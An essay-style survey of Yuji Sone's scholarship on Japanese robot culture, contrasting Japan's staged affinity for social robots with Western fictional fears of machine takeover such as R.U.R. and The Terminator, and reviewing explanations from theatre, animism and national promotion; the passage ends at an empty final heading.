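# Yuji Sone on Japanese Robots as Social Beings and Western Fears of Machine Takeover

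## Yuji Sone and the contrast between friendly and threatening robots

Yuji Sone (born 1954) is a performance scholar at Macquarie University in Sydney who studies robots as things that people put on show. In his main book, *Japanese Robot Culture* (2017), he examines the belief, long repeated by journalists, engineers and officials, that the Japanese have a special affinity for robots. According to this belief, the Japanese warmly accept robots as companions, while Westerners expect them to rebel. Sone traces the affinity to stories, staged events and Japan's picture of itself, rather than to a fixed trait of the Japanese.

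Most of the machines in Sone's book are social robots, which interact with people as companions, helpers or conversation partners. Examples include Pepper, a small white robot that talks to customers in SoftBank's phone shops, and Paro, a mechanical seal that soothes elderly people in care. The Western side of the comparison usually concerns machine takeover, in which machines escape human control and dominate or destroy people. The comparison is uneven because it sets real products against a fictional scenario.

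### From theatre to robots

Sone came to the study of robots through theatre and performance. According to his Macquarie University profile, he trained in Japan with the experimental theatre company Banyu-Inryoku, then produced media-based performance works in Australia throughout the 1990s. He also performed at festivals in cities including Adelaide and Cleveland. In his works he explored how live performance and technological systems interact, and examined questions of cultural representation. He continued to pursue both interests in his research, first at the University of New South Wales, where he held a fellowship from 2003 to 2006, and later at Macquarie.

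Sone has written about both robots and their admirers. *Robot Double* (2019), a chapter that first appeared in 2012, discusses Hiroshi Ishiguro, the roboticist known for androids that closely resemble living people, including himself. In 2014 Sone published three articles: "Realism of the Unreal"; "Imaginary Warriors", on giant fighting robots; and *Canted Desire*, on the performances of *otaku*, the devoted fans of Japanese comics and animation. More recently he has written about Keiichiro Shibuya's android opera and about Minder, Kodaiji Temple's android Buddhist priest (2025). He and Richard Savery edited *Cultural Technologies* (2025), a collection on robots and artificial intelligence in the performing arts, and his chapter on the robot avatar OriHime appeared in 2026.

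Between June 2021 and March 2023, Sone also ran an international seminar series funded by the Toshiba International Foundation. Its title, "programming Japanese affinity for robots", suggests that people deliberately create this affinity. For one session, the University of Sydney's *Japanese Culture and the Acceptance of Social Robots* (2021), he and the Sydney researcher Naoko Abe brought together Karl MacDorman, who studies why some humanlike robots repel people, and the robot designer Tomotaka Takahashi. Takahashi wrote in his abstract that many companies, including Google, had tried and failed to create a consumer robot market, which suggests that affinity alone is not enough to sell robots.

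Sone approaches robots as a theatre scholar, which William Andrews admitted sounds "somewhat niche" in his review of the book for The Japan Times. Sone argues that studies in science and engineering leave out how people represent robots and where they encounter them. He therefore concentrates on the performing robot, a robot that gains meaning when someone shows it to an audience, on a stage or in daily life. He places it within *geinō*, the Japanese umbrella term for performing arts, from festivals and sumo to kabuki.

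In 2009 an 18-metre statue of Gundam, a fighting machine from a television cartoon, stood on Odaiba Island in Tokyo Bay. It could only turn its head, light up and let off steam. Yet some 4.15 million people reportedly visited it in 52 days, as Sone recounts in "Imaginary Warriors", which Acaroglu and D'Cruz (2014) published in *Australasian Drama Studies*. They came to see a character they knew, at full size, in a setting the organisers had carefully arranged. LePage (2020), also a theatre scholar, argues in *The Importance of Realism, Character, and Genre* that theatrical elements such as character and genre can help designers make humanoid robots likeable.

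### R.U.R. and the artificial human

The robot first appeared as a character in a play. In *No Place for Robots*, Robertson (2020) derives the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, which she connects with drudgery and serfdom. The writer Karel Čapek and his artist brother Josef coined "robot" for Karel's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), which was published in 1920 and opened in Prague the next year. In the play, a factory mass-produces workers from a protoplasmic batter and exports them worldwide. After the makers give a new model emotions, the robots grow angry at their exploitation, revolt, and kill every human but one.

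The play's 1923 Japanese translator called these workers *jinzō-ningen*, "artificial humans", rather than *robotto*, the loanword now common in Japan. Andrews connects that choice with how dictionaries still differ. English dictionaries define a robot as a type of programmable machine, whereas Japanese ones define it as a controllable, artificial human. The Japanese definition may make it a little easier for a Japanese speaker to think of a robot as someone. Neither definition leaves much room for revolt, since the robot is either programmed or controlled.

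It is easy to read too much into the translation "artificial human", which was accurate because Čapek's robots have flesh. English speakers moved away from the play when they applied the word "robot" to metal machines, and Japanese writers later did the same.

Japanese audiences saw the same story of robot revolt when a company staged *R.U.R.* in Tokyo in 1924, and a flurry of Japanese robot stories followed, according to the publisher Red Circle Authors (2018). According to TJF's *Japanese Culture Now*, *R.U.R.* and Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*, in which a robot in the likeness of a woman incites workers to riot, were both box-office hits in Japan and led the public to think of a robot as a humanoid machine that works for people. The Japanese idea of the helpful robot thus owes much to two European stories of uprising. Robertson finds it odd that the dominant view of robots in Japan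 has been very positive since the 1920s, even though the robots of *R.U.R.* set out to destroy humanity.

### The contrast as writers usually tell it

Holland-Minkley's thesis (2010) describes the familiar contrast between Hollywood and Japanese robots. Hollywood makes summer blockbusters about the hubris of building machines as capable as ourselves, and the machines become cold, rational enslavers. Japanese storytellers reverse this trope with robots that are as emotional as people and often fight to defend them. Popular articles make the same contrast with newer titles, as in Reactor's *What Manga, Anime, and Japanese History Teaches Us About Loving Robots* (2019), where the Terminator represents the Western machine.

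The Frankenstein narrative, in which an artificial being turns on its maker, underlies the Western half of the contrast. Mary Shelley's 1818 novel has only one such being, but Victor Frankenstein destroys the mate he has begun to build for it because he fears that the pair would breed and endanger humankind. Čapek wrote about a whole workforce of artificial beings instead of one. In *The Terminator* (1984), the rebel is Skynet, a military computer network that tries to exterminate people.

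The roboticist Heather Knight explains the pattern in religious terms in an essay that Anime News Network (2014) summarised. She argues that if creating humans is God's role, anyone who builds a humanlike machine usurps it and must expect a bad end. Japanese thought, in her account, has no such hierarchy of species, so people expect new technology to complement human society. *R.U.R.* only partly fits this explanation, because exploitation sets off the revolt. Its robots do not fit Holland-Minkley's description either, since they rebel only once they can feel.

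Writers nearly always begin the Japanese side of the contrast with Astro Boy, the friendly robot child Osamu Tezuka created in the 1950s. They often turn next to the robot cat Doraemon, and then to many heroic machines.

In *Robot Double*, Sone contrasts a "more accommodating view of the robot in Japan" with an "oppositional view" of human and robot in Western cultural representations. He traces the Western view back further than Frankenstein, to the idea that the human body is a kind of machine. He follows this idea from Aristotle and Descartes to the physician Julien Offroy de La Mettrie, who published *L'Homme machine* in 1747, and on to the American roboticist Rodney Brooks, who writes that we and our children are machines. Sone's account of the Western tradition therefore includes enthusiasts as well as alarmists, since Brooks, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil conclude from this idea that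 humans and machines will inevitably grow together.

Later scholars cite him for broader statements. In *Imagining New Futures*, a study of robot exhibits at a Tokyo science museum, Brødsgaard (2025) cites pages 6 to 9 of *Japanese Robot Culture* when she writes that people describe the Anglo-American world as reacting to the "Robot Revolution" in the opposite way from Japan. She cites pages 351 to 355 of "Realism of the Unreal" for the idea that Japanese media show robots favourably, whereas Western films often show them as dangerous and cold. *What Other Movement Is There?* (2024), a survey of 25 dance works with robots, cites Sone's book for its opening claim that the way robots move often represents violence and danger in mainstream Western imaginaries, again with *The Terminator* as the example.

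Brødsgaard does not endorse what she reports. She divides research on Japanese robotics into work that accepts a uniquely Japanese affinity for robots and work that tries to show how people construct the idea, and she puts her own study in the second group. She uses Sone as a source for how people talk about the Japanese and robots rather than for how the Japanese feel.

### Exceptions on both sides

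Friendly robots are easy to find in the West. The technology site Compare the Cloud says that for every Skynet there is a WALL-E or an R2-D2. Unimate, the first industrial robot, is a better example because it was real. In 1966 it appeared on Johnny Carson's American talk show. Frumer and Šabanović, in *The politics of mise-en-scène technologies*, describe how it amazed the audience by playing golf, conducting an orchestra, pouring a beer and lighting Carson's cigarette. Its backers had arranged the appearance as a stunt to sell the machine to manufacturers. Sone studies this sort of staged encounter in Japan, but this one took place in the United States, the country that also produced *The Terminator*.

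Japanese fiction is also full of destructive robots, and Sone describes several in *Imaginary Warriors*. In the original plot of the 1956 comic *Iron Man Number 28*, the Japanese military builds a giant remote-controlled robot as a super-weapon to save the empire at the end of the Second World War. *Mobile Suit Gundam*, which began in 1979, depicts an endless war with some brutality and no clear right side. Brødsgaard, citing Sone's book, lists *Gundam* among the heroic depictions of robots, which is understandable, but "friendly" would be a poor description of the series.

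These war machines are only a limited exception, because they remain under human control. A person holds the remote control of Iron Man Number 28, and human pilots sit inside the mobile suits of *Gundam*, so humans are responsible for the killing. The machines are evidence against the claim that Japanese robots are harmless, but they don't settle whether Japanese writers tell fewer stories of machine takeover. Robertson mentions evil robots in Japanese science fiction but still judges the overall picture positive.

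Unease about artificial people also has a long Japanese history. MacDorman, in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, finds warnings against human doubles in the work of the playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724) and of Mori Masahiro, the robotics professor who in 1970 described the eerie feeling that an almost-human figure can produce. Sone devotes part of a chapter to the artist Kenji Yanobe, whose gigantic fire-breathing robot doll is meant to look strange. Brødsgaard cites the historian Yulia Frumer, who found many cases of Japanese people terrified of machines before the war. The fear persists in the Japanese dispute over autonomous weapons, the subject of a chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that includes a picture of Astro Boy, a slogan against "killer robots" and a manga about whether they are coming.

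The contrast still holds as a tendency. It can hardly be more than that, because "the West" usually groups Europe and the United States together and, as Brødsgaard points out, Japan itself varies considerably by region.

### Stories, feelings and dangers

Even if it is presented only as a tendency, the contrast conflates three claims, about what stories depict, what people feel, and how dangerous machines are. An essay for the Williams Foundation, an Australian defence think tank, moves quickly between them. It begins with a quarrel between two characters in a film about police robots, then turns to Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's real warnings about artificial intelligence. It then contrasts the "negative talk in the West" with a Japanese perspective, for which its evidence is Astro Boy.

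Learning what stories depict requires reading and watching a great many of them, including those that don't fit the pattern, while learning what people feel requires asking or observing them. Brødsgaard reports that no quantitative study has shown a significant difference between how the Japanese and Westerners feel about robots. Stories are also an uncertain guide to feelings, since the Tokyo audience of 1924 watched robots wipe out humanity on stage and, if Robertson is right, came away fascinated.

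How dangerous a machine is depends on what it can do and who, if anyone, can stop it, not on how much people like it. Robertson notes that industrial robots can inflict serious injuries, and that one manufacturer has given its robot Baxter an animated face on a tablet screen. Eye contact can help workers stay safe near such a machine, but the face doesn't make a blow from its arm any less harmful. By the same reasoning, a fear that people first learned from a novel might still be sensible.

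Sone studies stories and feelings, and especially how they affect each other. In the 1980s, observers called Japan the "Robot Kingdom" for its lead in industrial robotics and its apparent readiness to accept robots (Sabanovic, 2014). The Japan Foundation, Sydney promised audiences of *Human Meets Robot* (2017), a series of talks with Sone among the speakers, "a deeper appreciation of Japan's affinity for robots", as though the affinity were an established fact. Sone instead asks how people created this affinity and how they maintain it.

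## Sone's explanation of the Japanese affinity for robots

Sone argues that the Japanese affinity for robots keeps reproducing itself. In *Japanese Robot Culture*, he calls it the "outcome of a complex loop of representation and expectation" and places this loop within Japan's long struggle with modernity. "Representation" refers to the robots people see in comics, films and exhibitions, and "expectation" to what they then assume a real robot will be like. Fuoco (2022) quotes the passage in *Could a robot become a successful actor?* and adopts Sone's view in her study of an android on stage.

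In rough outline, the loop begins with comics and cartoons, which give future engineers a picture of the robot they want to build. The engineers' prototypes resemble those characters, and companies and ministries present them to the public as Japan's future. Audiences learn to expect friendly robots, and the next comics, prototypes and exhibitions meet that expectation.

Japan's experience of modernity explains why people would sustain this affinity for robots. Western powers forced Japan to open its borders in the nineteenth century, and it then industrialised quickly on Western models. After the Second World War, as Brødsgaard recounts, rebuilding tied technological progress to national identity. A friendly robot that seems to come from Japanese culture lets Japan be modern without being merely Western.

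Sone calls the affinity theatrical because people in Japan commonly picture robots in terms of actors, audiences and settings. He also calls it performative, meaning that people sustain the idea by acting it out again in new versions. Unlike the belief in a national trait, his view implies that the affinity should weaken if the performances stopped or began to show robots as menacing.

### Astro Boy and the engineers

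Tezuka's *Astro Boy* comic began in 1951 and ran for 18 years in a boys' magazine. The television series followed in 1963 and reached 193 episodes, according to Krebs (2006), in *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots*. An editorial from the Japanese research institute ATR includes a parent's memory of children crowding into the only house in the neighbourhood with a television. Their hero, Astro Boy, was friendly but armed, with machine guns in his shorts.

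Many of Japan's roboticists trace their careers to Astro Boy. Minoru Asada of Osaka University read the comics and watched the programme as a boy. "I became curious to know what human beings are", he says in an article from the Japan Economic Foundation, and he gives this as his reason for building robots. Sone writes of an "Astro Boy syndrome" among such engineers. Andrews, putting Sone's point more bluntly in The Japan Times, writes that they are trying to make their childhood fantasies real and that many of them openly admit it.

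MIT Technology Review reported that Honda would build about a dozen copies of its P-3 humanoid for a consortium of university and government engineers, with a first-year budget of around $8 million. Western observers wondered why anyone would want such robots, and Japanese researchers replied that a cartoon had inspired their work.

These replies are fairly weak evidence of what caused Japanese robotics. Millions of Japanese children watched *Astro Boy*, and most of them did not become roboticists. The story also makes a charming answer for a journalist, and it leaves out the ministries and companies that paid for the work. But Sone's argument doesn't depend on the engineers being right about their own motives. Each time an engineer tells the story, he links his machine to a character the public already loves, which reinforces the loop whether or not the story is true.

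In his chapter on robotics and representation, Sone argues that the robots of comics and animation lend real humanoid prototypes a certain presence, which makes them familiar and unthreatening. A metal figure walking across a room might otherwise be alarming, but if it resembles a childhood hero, the audience already associates it with that hero's personality.

The Japan Mint also issued commemorative coins on 7 April 2003, the date Tezuka had set for his hero's birth. MIT Technology Review's *Humanoids for the Home* (2004) reported that the government hoped humanoids would be common in middle-class homes by 2010.

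Sone accepts the common explanation that friendly robots in the media helped produce the Japanese affinity for robots, but he adds that what people did with those characters afterwards also contributed.

### Expos and the ASIMO shows

The world's fairs held in Japan show the loop most directly. Tezuka, who had taught children to love a fictional robot, designed the display of physical robots in the bakery company Fujipan's pavilion at Expo 1970 in Osaka. The display included a dancing robot and a seven-foot blue robot that took photographs, according to *1970 – Expo '70 Fujipan Pavillion Robots*. The BIE, the body that oversees world expos, reports that a traditional seven-storey pagoda elsewhere on the site housed a voice-activated robot.

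Sone follows these spectacles through the 1985 Tsukuba expo, the 1990 garden and greenery exposition in Osaka and the 2005 Aichi expo. He finds that they presented nationalistic and promotional stories as entertainment, with robots as symbols of the future. The shows acted out relations between people and robots that did not yet exist, so that the public could see what such relations might look like.

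Aichi was the largest rehearsal of this kind. Šabanović, who was one of more than 22 million visitors, describes in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* about a hundred robots that cleaned, gave directions, guarded the site and looked after children. The economy ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry, and the expo served as a field test. A robotics association and a state technology agency wrote special safety guidelines so that no mishap would "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives". The organisers seem to have thought that a single accident could damage public acceptance of robots.

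Sone compares the exhibitions of Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO in Japan with its 2007 Australian tour. According to Andrews, Sone asks what Honda presumably believed each audience expected. Allen (2007) reports in *ASIMO in a town near you* that the Australian show, called "Alive & Unplugged", opened in a marquee at a Melbourne shopping centre, with free admission for five days. The motoring site MotoAus promised 25 minutes with a radio host and some of the country's "hottest DJs", during which ASIMO would run, dance, hold hands and play soccer.

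A later Japanese show had a different tone from the Australian one, which was a variety act. Kateigaho International's *Meet Our Robot Friends! 3* (2019) describes ASIMO's demonstration at the Miraikan, the Tokyo science museum that Brødsgaard studied. The robot ran, kicked a ball and talked about the history of two-legged robots, then asked the audience what kinds of robots they would like to live with. Part of the difference must come from the venues, since museums are more serious places than shopping centres, and the shows were also twelve years apart.

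Sone discusses Honda's shows in terms of cultural essentialism, which means explaining behaviour by a supposedly fixed and shared national character. A company that assumes the Japanese want robot companions will stage a show about companionship. The audience's response to the show then looks like proof of the assumption.

### What the public learns at the Miraikan

Of the common explanations, Sone most fully accepts state and corporate promotion. Andrews reports that, in Sone's view, government programmes, the media, manufacturers and developers sustain the idea of Japan as a robot-loving country. But Sone does not see the public as dupes, because in his account a staged robot has meaning only if the event makes sense to the people watching it. Promoters therefore have to work with stories their audience already knows.

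Brødsgaard studied how this work is done at one museum, the Miraikan, which opened in 2001 under a government plan to revive innovation after the recession of the 1990s. She gathered its online material in 2020–2021 and again in late 2023, and visited twice in 2023, before and after a new robot exhibition opened. In one new exhibit, visitors carry a tablet through a model city of the future and follow one of three stories. One is about what would happen if a robot became your friend, and another if a robot could take over your work.

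She argues that the museum uses the story of a Japanese love of robots to legitimise a future in which social robots help solve the problems of an ageing population and a stagnant economy. She calls this autocommunication, the semiotician Yuri Lotman's term for a culture's messages to itself. The exhibits changed during her study from Ishiguro's lifelike androids to small, cute companions, but she found the same ideology behind both.

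Her evidence is about the messages, and a visitor can enjoy a robot show without wanting a robot at home. The last step of Sone's loop, in which audiences come to feel what the exhibitions suggest, needs evidence about the audiences. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (呉羽, 2021) reviews some of it in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), including a 2009 comparison of Japanese and American university staff by MacDorman and colleagues. The Japanese staff gave more favourable answers about robots on a questionnaire, but the two groups did not differ on a timed association test, which aims to measure attitudes that people don't state.

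Kureha suggests that Japanese society may put more pressure on people to speak well of robots. That would fit Sone's account, since people would have learned which attitude others expect of them. Kureha warns that this is only a suggestion, because university staff are a poor sample of a nation and researchers dispute what the association test measures.

### Shinto, Buddhism and the souls of machines

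Many writers attribute the Japanese affinity for robots to ancient beliefs rather than to recent promotion. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, recognises *kami*, spirits or vital forces that dwell in trees, rocks and animals. According to the theory of techno-animism, the Japanese readily extend this belief to machines. Some versions of the theory also credit Buddhism.

The theory is fairly young. Kureha traces it to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao at an industrial design congress in Kyoto. Umesao declared that the gods had begun to inhabit buildings, machines and tools. As evidence he cited the New Year customs of hanging sacred ropes on cars and setting rice cakes before the telephone and the television. Takuji Okuno coined the name "techno-animism" in 1983, and the American anthropologist Anne Allison spread it abroad with a book in 2006.

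There is a serious case for the theory. The evidence includes the New Year customs, the funerals that owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held for their machines, and old Japanese tales of tools that acquire souls after long use. Kureha also cites two surveys. In one, Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish students to say that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In the other, Japanese students were more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in an object. He concludes that the theory has some empirical support on this point.

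But believing that a thing has a soul doesn't mean liking it. Kureha observes that someone who hits a faulty television is both treating it as a living creature and attacking it. The tools in the old tales sometimes curse their owners. He also finds that most surveys of warmth towards robots contradict the idea that this warmth is peculiar to the Japanese. The surveys thus support the claim about souls but don't explain the affinity.

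In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi disputes the history behind the theory, pointing out that scholars know very little about early Shinto. He attributes the familiar picture of an ancient, egalitarian religion of nature largely to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who were looking for the roots of national identity. He also notes that a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, a favourite example of Shinto animism among scholars, was Buddhist. A journalist who interviewed its designer and the chapel's curator was told that it never forgot an anniversary and that the service was free.

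Gygi finds another difficulty in the work of Robert Geraci, who supports the Shinto explanation. Japanese factories often held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s, but dropped them as robots became more common. If the ceremonies had expressed a deep belief that robots are sacred, they should have continued after the novelty wore off. Gygi calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning that it describes what scholars think the Japanese believe.

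Brødsgaard also reports a simpler objection, which Frumer makes in writing about Gakutensoku, a Japanese humanoid robot from 1928. If spirits fill every object, an engineer doesn't need to give a robot a human shape to make it feel familiar. A believer could reply that a face makes the spirit easier to notice, so the objection is strongest against the crudest version of the theory.

Sone is more sympathetic to the religious explanation than these critics are. The journalist Timothy Hornyak and the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan hold that Buddhist thought and animism underlie the affinity. In *Robot Double*, Sone calls this view an "insight" that his chapter "elaborates upon". He links Ishiguro's reflexive anthropomorphism, the use of a robot as a double through which people examine themselves, equally to Buddhism and Japanese mythology. Andrews reports that the later book also draws on Buddhism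 and animism to discuss robot contests as events where the maker is not the robot's master.

Sone therefore qualifies the religious explanation without rejecting it. In his account, religion supplies ideas that particular people use, as Ishiguro does when he discusses his androids. People can revise or abandon these ideas, unlike a fixed national character. The distinction is sound but easy to miss, and a reader of *Robot Double* could come away believing that Buddhism causes the Japanese to like robots.

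Gygi's alternative would help Sone's explanation. He argues that Japan has a long history of techniques for making objects seem alive, such as the "eye-opening" ceremony that consecrates a statue of the Buddha. Worshippers don't expect the statue to move, and they regard it as a miracle if it does. On this view the impression of life comes from the ritual and its setting, which is very close to what Sone says about robots on a stage.

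### Mechanical dolls and invented tradition

Another popular explanation begins with *karakuri ningyō*, the wooden mechanical dolls of the Edo period (roughly 1600 to 1867). Writers often present them as the ancestors of modern robots, and the organisers at Aichi placed several at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion to make the same point.

Šabanović treats this ancestry as an invented tradition, the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for a recent practice that people present as age-old. The dolls were real, but they had become relatively obscure by the time enthusiasts revived them in the 1960s. The revival answered the charge that Japan had taken its technology from elsewhere. The dolls were weak evidence against that charge because, as Brødsgaard notes, Edo craftsmen had built them with imported Dutch clockwork. She adds that ancient China, ancient Greece and Europe also had automata. The dolls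 did not prevent fear of robots either, since popular Japanese pictures of the 1930s showed threatening robots arriving from abroad.

Andrews's outline of Sone's historical account starts with Gakutensoku in the 1920s and does not mention the dolls. Sone's argument gives the dolls little role in causing the affinity. They fit it better as something exhibitors display to make the affinity look old.

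New machines can acquire a tradition in the same way. The seal robot Paro comes with a birth certificate, styled like a Japanese family register, that lists Nanto City as its birthplace. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, compares its workmanship to the area's old crafts, and the city's silk museum displays a Paro on locally woven cloth. Šabanović, who worked in the Paro laboratory and saw much of this firsthand, concludes that such stories reassure people but also make it harder to discuss what the new machines might do to society.

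### One image, two uses

Paro's family register also has a political side. Kureha relays the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson's observation that the robot seal received one, although foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have one unless they become citizens. This is a small case of techno-nationalism, which means using technology to prove a nation's identity and strength. Robertson finds a larger case in official visions of the robot-assisted home. According to Leonardo's *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, these visions revive a patriarchal ideal of the family while promising Japan global leadership. Robertson also recalls that when she raised women's work with Japanese roboticists, they often used the contrast with the West to cut her off, calling it a Western way of thinking.

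Techno-Orientalism is outsiders' view of Japan as a strange, futuristic society filled with machines. It grew in the West in the 1980s, and Brødsgaard suggests that it has since turned into a "wacky orientalism" in which Japan is simply a crazy country full of robots. Techno-Orientalism and techno-nationalism both rely on the image of the Japanese as uniquely at home with machines. Japanese officials present this image as a reason to admire the country, while foreign journalists tend to treat it as a curiosity.

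The Robot Restaurant, a noisy burlesque of dancers and machines in Tokyo's Kabukicho entertainment district, sold the Japanese affinity for robots to tourists as a curiosity. People in Tokyo staged this version of Japan for foreigners; foreigners did not impose it. Sone stresses that performers and spectators took part knowingly and enthusiastically. According to Andrews, who thought this section one of the book's most enlightening, Sone also compares the show to a prewar cabaret. The comparison gives the restaurant an ordinary precedent in local nightlife, whereas a foreign visitor might have seen only the inexplicable Japanese.

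Sone has since extended his argument to opera. Andrews had complained that the 2017 book left out an opera about the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, which the composer Keiichiro Shibuya helped create in 2012. In Sone and Savery's *Cultural Technologies* (2025), Sone devotes a chapter to Shibuya's later work with an android performer and subtitles it "The Theatrics of Exoticism". The subtitle presents Japan's strangeness as a stage effect, which in this case a Japanese composer produces.

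## How robots come to be treated as social beings

The loop of stories and expectations explains why a Japanese audience might be well disposed towards a robot before meeting it. It doesn't explain what happens when they meet, so Sone turns to theatre. In his account, a robot becomes social when someone gives it a setting and a role and the people watching are willing to take part.

The Gundam statue performed nightly after its owners moved it to a Tokyo shopping mall in 2012. It made its few movements in time with a story from the cartoon. At the end, a hatch opened in its chest to show the human characters on a video monitor, just before the machine went into battle in the story. In his article for the journal issue that Acaroglu and D'Cruz edited, Sone writes that the audience for such shows understands the robot "to be unreal", and he thinks this leaves people free to fantasise about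 it.

### Strangers, puppets and willing spectators

Sone places robots among *geinō*, the performing arts. In a passage that Andrews quotes in The Japan Times, Sone describes *geinō* practitioners as "strangers" who crossed between the sacred and the profane, and between inside and outside. Andrews takes him to mean that robots hold a similar position. Such a stranger has a recognised place in the community without quite belonging to it, so people can welcome a robot as a performer before they have decided what it is.

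In 2009, Kobe put up a 15-metre statue of Iron Man Number 28, a fictional robot that was once an imperial weapon, to attract visitors after rebuilding from the 1995 earthquake. Sone reports hearsay that people now regard it as a kind of guardian deity, like the statues of Buddhist demon gods.

"Double vision" means seeing the object and the character at the same time. Anyone who has enjoyed a puppet show has done this, seeing both a thing made of wood and cloth and a character who is unhappy. Mori made a related point about *bunraku*, Japan's classical puppet theatre, when he proposed the uncanny valley. LePage stresses that in Mori's argument the puppet's appeal depends on its "total appearance". From a seat in the theatre, its moving eyes and hands make it seem human, though close up it looks much less so. Because Mori was writing about engineering rather than performance, his argument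 gives independent support to Sone's view that how people see a robot depends heavily on the setting.

In participatory spectatorship, spectators knowingly imagine life in an object that has none. Sone's best example is Kuratas, a four-metre robot with a cockpit, which its makers demonstrated at a hobbyists' festival in 2012. A model climbed in, waved the robot's arms and pretended to shoot down a drone. The robot's guns fire plastic pellets when the pilot smiles. Sone says that the creators and audiences of such shows know how ridiculous the shows are and enjoy knowing it.

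Spectators may know that the robot is unreal and still accept the organiser's idea of the future. The Kuratas demonstration ended with an announcement that the machine was for sale, and Sone observes that "larger concerns" can co-opt the fantasies that such shows release.

*Theater as a Site for Technology Demonstration and Knowledge Production* compares robot theatre in Japan and Taiwan, and finds that both use humanlike machines to make the robot actors seem capable of acting for themselves, but that the Japanese project gives its audience a larger role. Its spectators use what they know of social life to judge whether the robot is convincing, and their judgements are meant to help researchers understand how people and robots interact.

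### Fighters and fools

Robo-One is a Japanese contest in which small two-legged robots, mostly built by hobbyists, fight each other. According to the summary of Sone's chapter on such competitions, the robots act as intermediaries, and participants project themselves into them. The relation resembles that of a puppeteer to a puppet, except that when a robot falls over, its builder loses in front of friends and rivals. Much of the social interaction at the contest is therefore between people, through the robots.

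This kind of projection needs a robot that does roughly what its builder wants. The robots in Bacarobo, a comedy contest whose name plays on the Japanese for "idiot robot", don't have to do this. They have no practical use and only have to make people laugh. Sone (2010), in *More than objects*, argues that the contest borrows from Japanese variety shows to create a "temporary, consensual reality" in which a robot can be a comedian. He describes how combining the figures of the clown and the robot as magical object makes whatever is uncertain about the machine acceptable and even endearing.

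Andrews found Sone's comparison of Bacarobo with *manzai* illuminating. In this form of stand-up comedy, one partner plays the fool and the other corrects him. The comedy comes from the fool's mistakes, and the partner's exasperation shows the audience how to take them. A robot that stalls or misunderstands could therefore fit the fool's role well. In Sone's later account, humour helps an audience accommodate something "imperfect, strange, or unfamiliar".

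The word "consensual" limits what Bacarobo can prove. People who come to a comedy contest have agreed to be amused, but only while they are there. They haven't agreed to find a faulty robot endearing when it is supposed to be bringing their medicine.

### The failure of *Sayonara*

*Sayonara* (2010) is a play of about 25 minutes by the director Oriza Hirata, made with Ishiguro. In it, an android companion reads poetry to a dying young woman and talks with her about life and death. The American actress Bryerly Long played the woman in the production that toured to Melbourne in 2012. Geminoid F, an android that Ishiguro modelled on a real woman, played the companion.

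Sone counts the play a failure. D'Cruz, who saw the Melbourne production, also writes in the issue he edited with Acaroglu that it "fails as drama", though he found the failure compelling. He calls the android, Geminoid F, an expensive puppet. A metal rod held it to its seat, and a hidden operator controlled its movements. The human actors mostly sat still as well, and delivered their lines "somewhat mechanically".

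On Sone's theory, being a puppet should be no disadvantage to the android in *Sayonara*; the problem is how the play uses it. In a passage that Fuoco quotes, Sone writes that Hirata's staging "works hard to hide the liminality of the robot", meaning its position between object and person. Puppet theatre and Bacarobo keep that position visible and let the audience play with it. *Sayonara* instead presents the android's human likeness as something to admire, which encourages the audience to notice every way in which it doesn't seem human.

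Sone adds that the same staging lets the robots stand for the social "other". According to Andrews, Sone complains that the androids are to some extent "typecast" as foreign outsiders. Fuoco reports that the woman on whom Ishiguro modelled Geminoid F was partly of foreign origin. Unlike the stranger of *geinō*, who could cross from one zone to another, a typecast foreigner has to stay where the play puts her.

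Fuoco judges the performance much more kindly. She thinks that within a few minutes the audience forgets that Geminoid F is a sophisticated puppet. If she is right, *Sayonara* succeeded in making the audience see only the character, but it didn't produce double vision, which requires seeing the puppet as well.

D'Cruz cites one account of the North American tour in which spectators were astonished to find the robots more sensitive than the humans. He replies that nobody can tell whether they responded to the android or to the dramatic situation, since the right staging could make an audience identify with a wooden chair. This argument supports Sone's mechanism, but it also suggests that Geminoid F itself contributed very little to the audience's response.

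### The robot as a double

In ordinary anthropomorphism, a person attributes human qualities to a thing. In the reflexive kind that Sone finds in Ishiguro, the attention returns to the person. The builder at Robo-One sees himself in his robot fighter. Ishiguro builds copies of people because he thinks copying a human being is a way to learn what a human being is, which explains why he would put an android on stage. He studies *sonzai-kan*, the feeling that another person is present, and a theatre provides an audience that may or may not feel it.

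Sone ties this way of thinking to Buddhism and mythology, which sounds much like the cultural essentialism he criticises in others. He adds to this suspicion in *Imaginary Warriors*, where he writes that shows of fighting robots rely on "existing cultural predispositions toward positive reception". If Japanese audiences were already disposed to like robots before the show, the performance explains less of their response than he suggests.

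The best reply is that the predisposition has a recent origin. Sone borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of a "social imaginary", the background of images and norms through which people picture how they fit together in society. He says that the fighting robot became a natural part of this background for the generations that grew up after the war. People acquired this taste from comics in the 1950s and later, so it is not a fixed part of the national character, and later generations may lose it.

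Nor do Ishiguro's Buddhist ideas prove anything about the Japanese in general, any more than Brooks's view that people are machines does about Americans.

This reply defends the chapter on Ishiguro, but it defends the book less successfully. There, Sone says that concepts from theatre must first take account of "particularly Japanese understandings" of how objects perform and what spectators do. That claim is about audiences in general, so it needs evidence from them. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, makes a more cautious claim after fieldwork among Japanese roboticists and robot owners. She treats their references to Shinto, Buddhism and friendly cartoon robots as "cultural vocabularies" they use to explain and justify what they do. On that view, a tradition can matter a great deal to how people talk about robots without causing their attachment to them.

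### Care and the person who may not know

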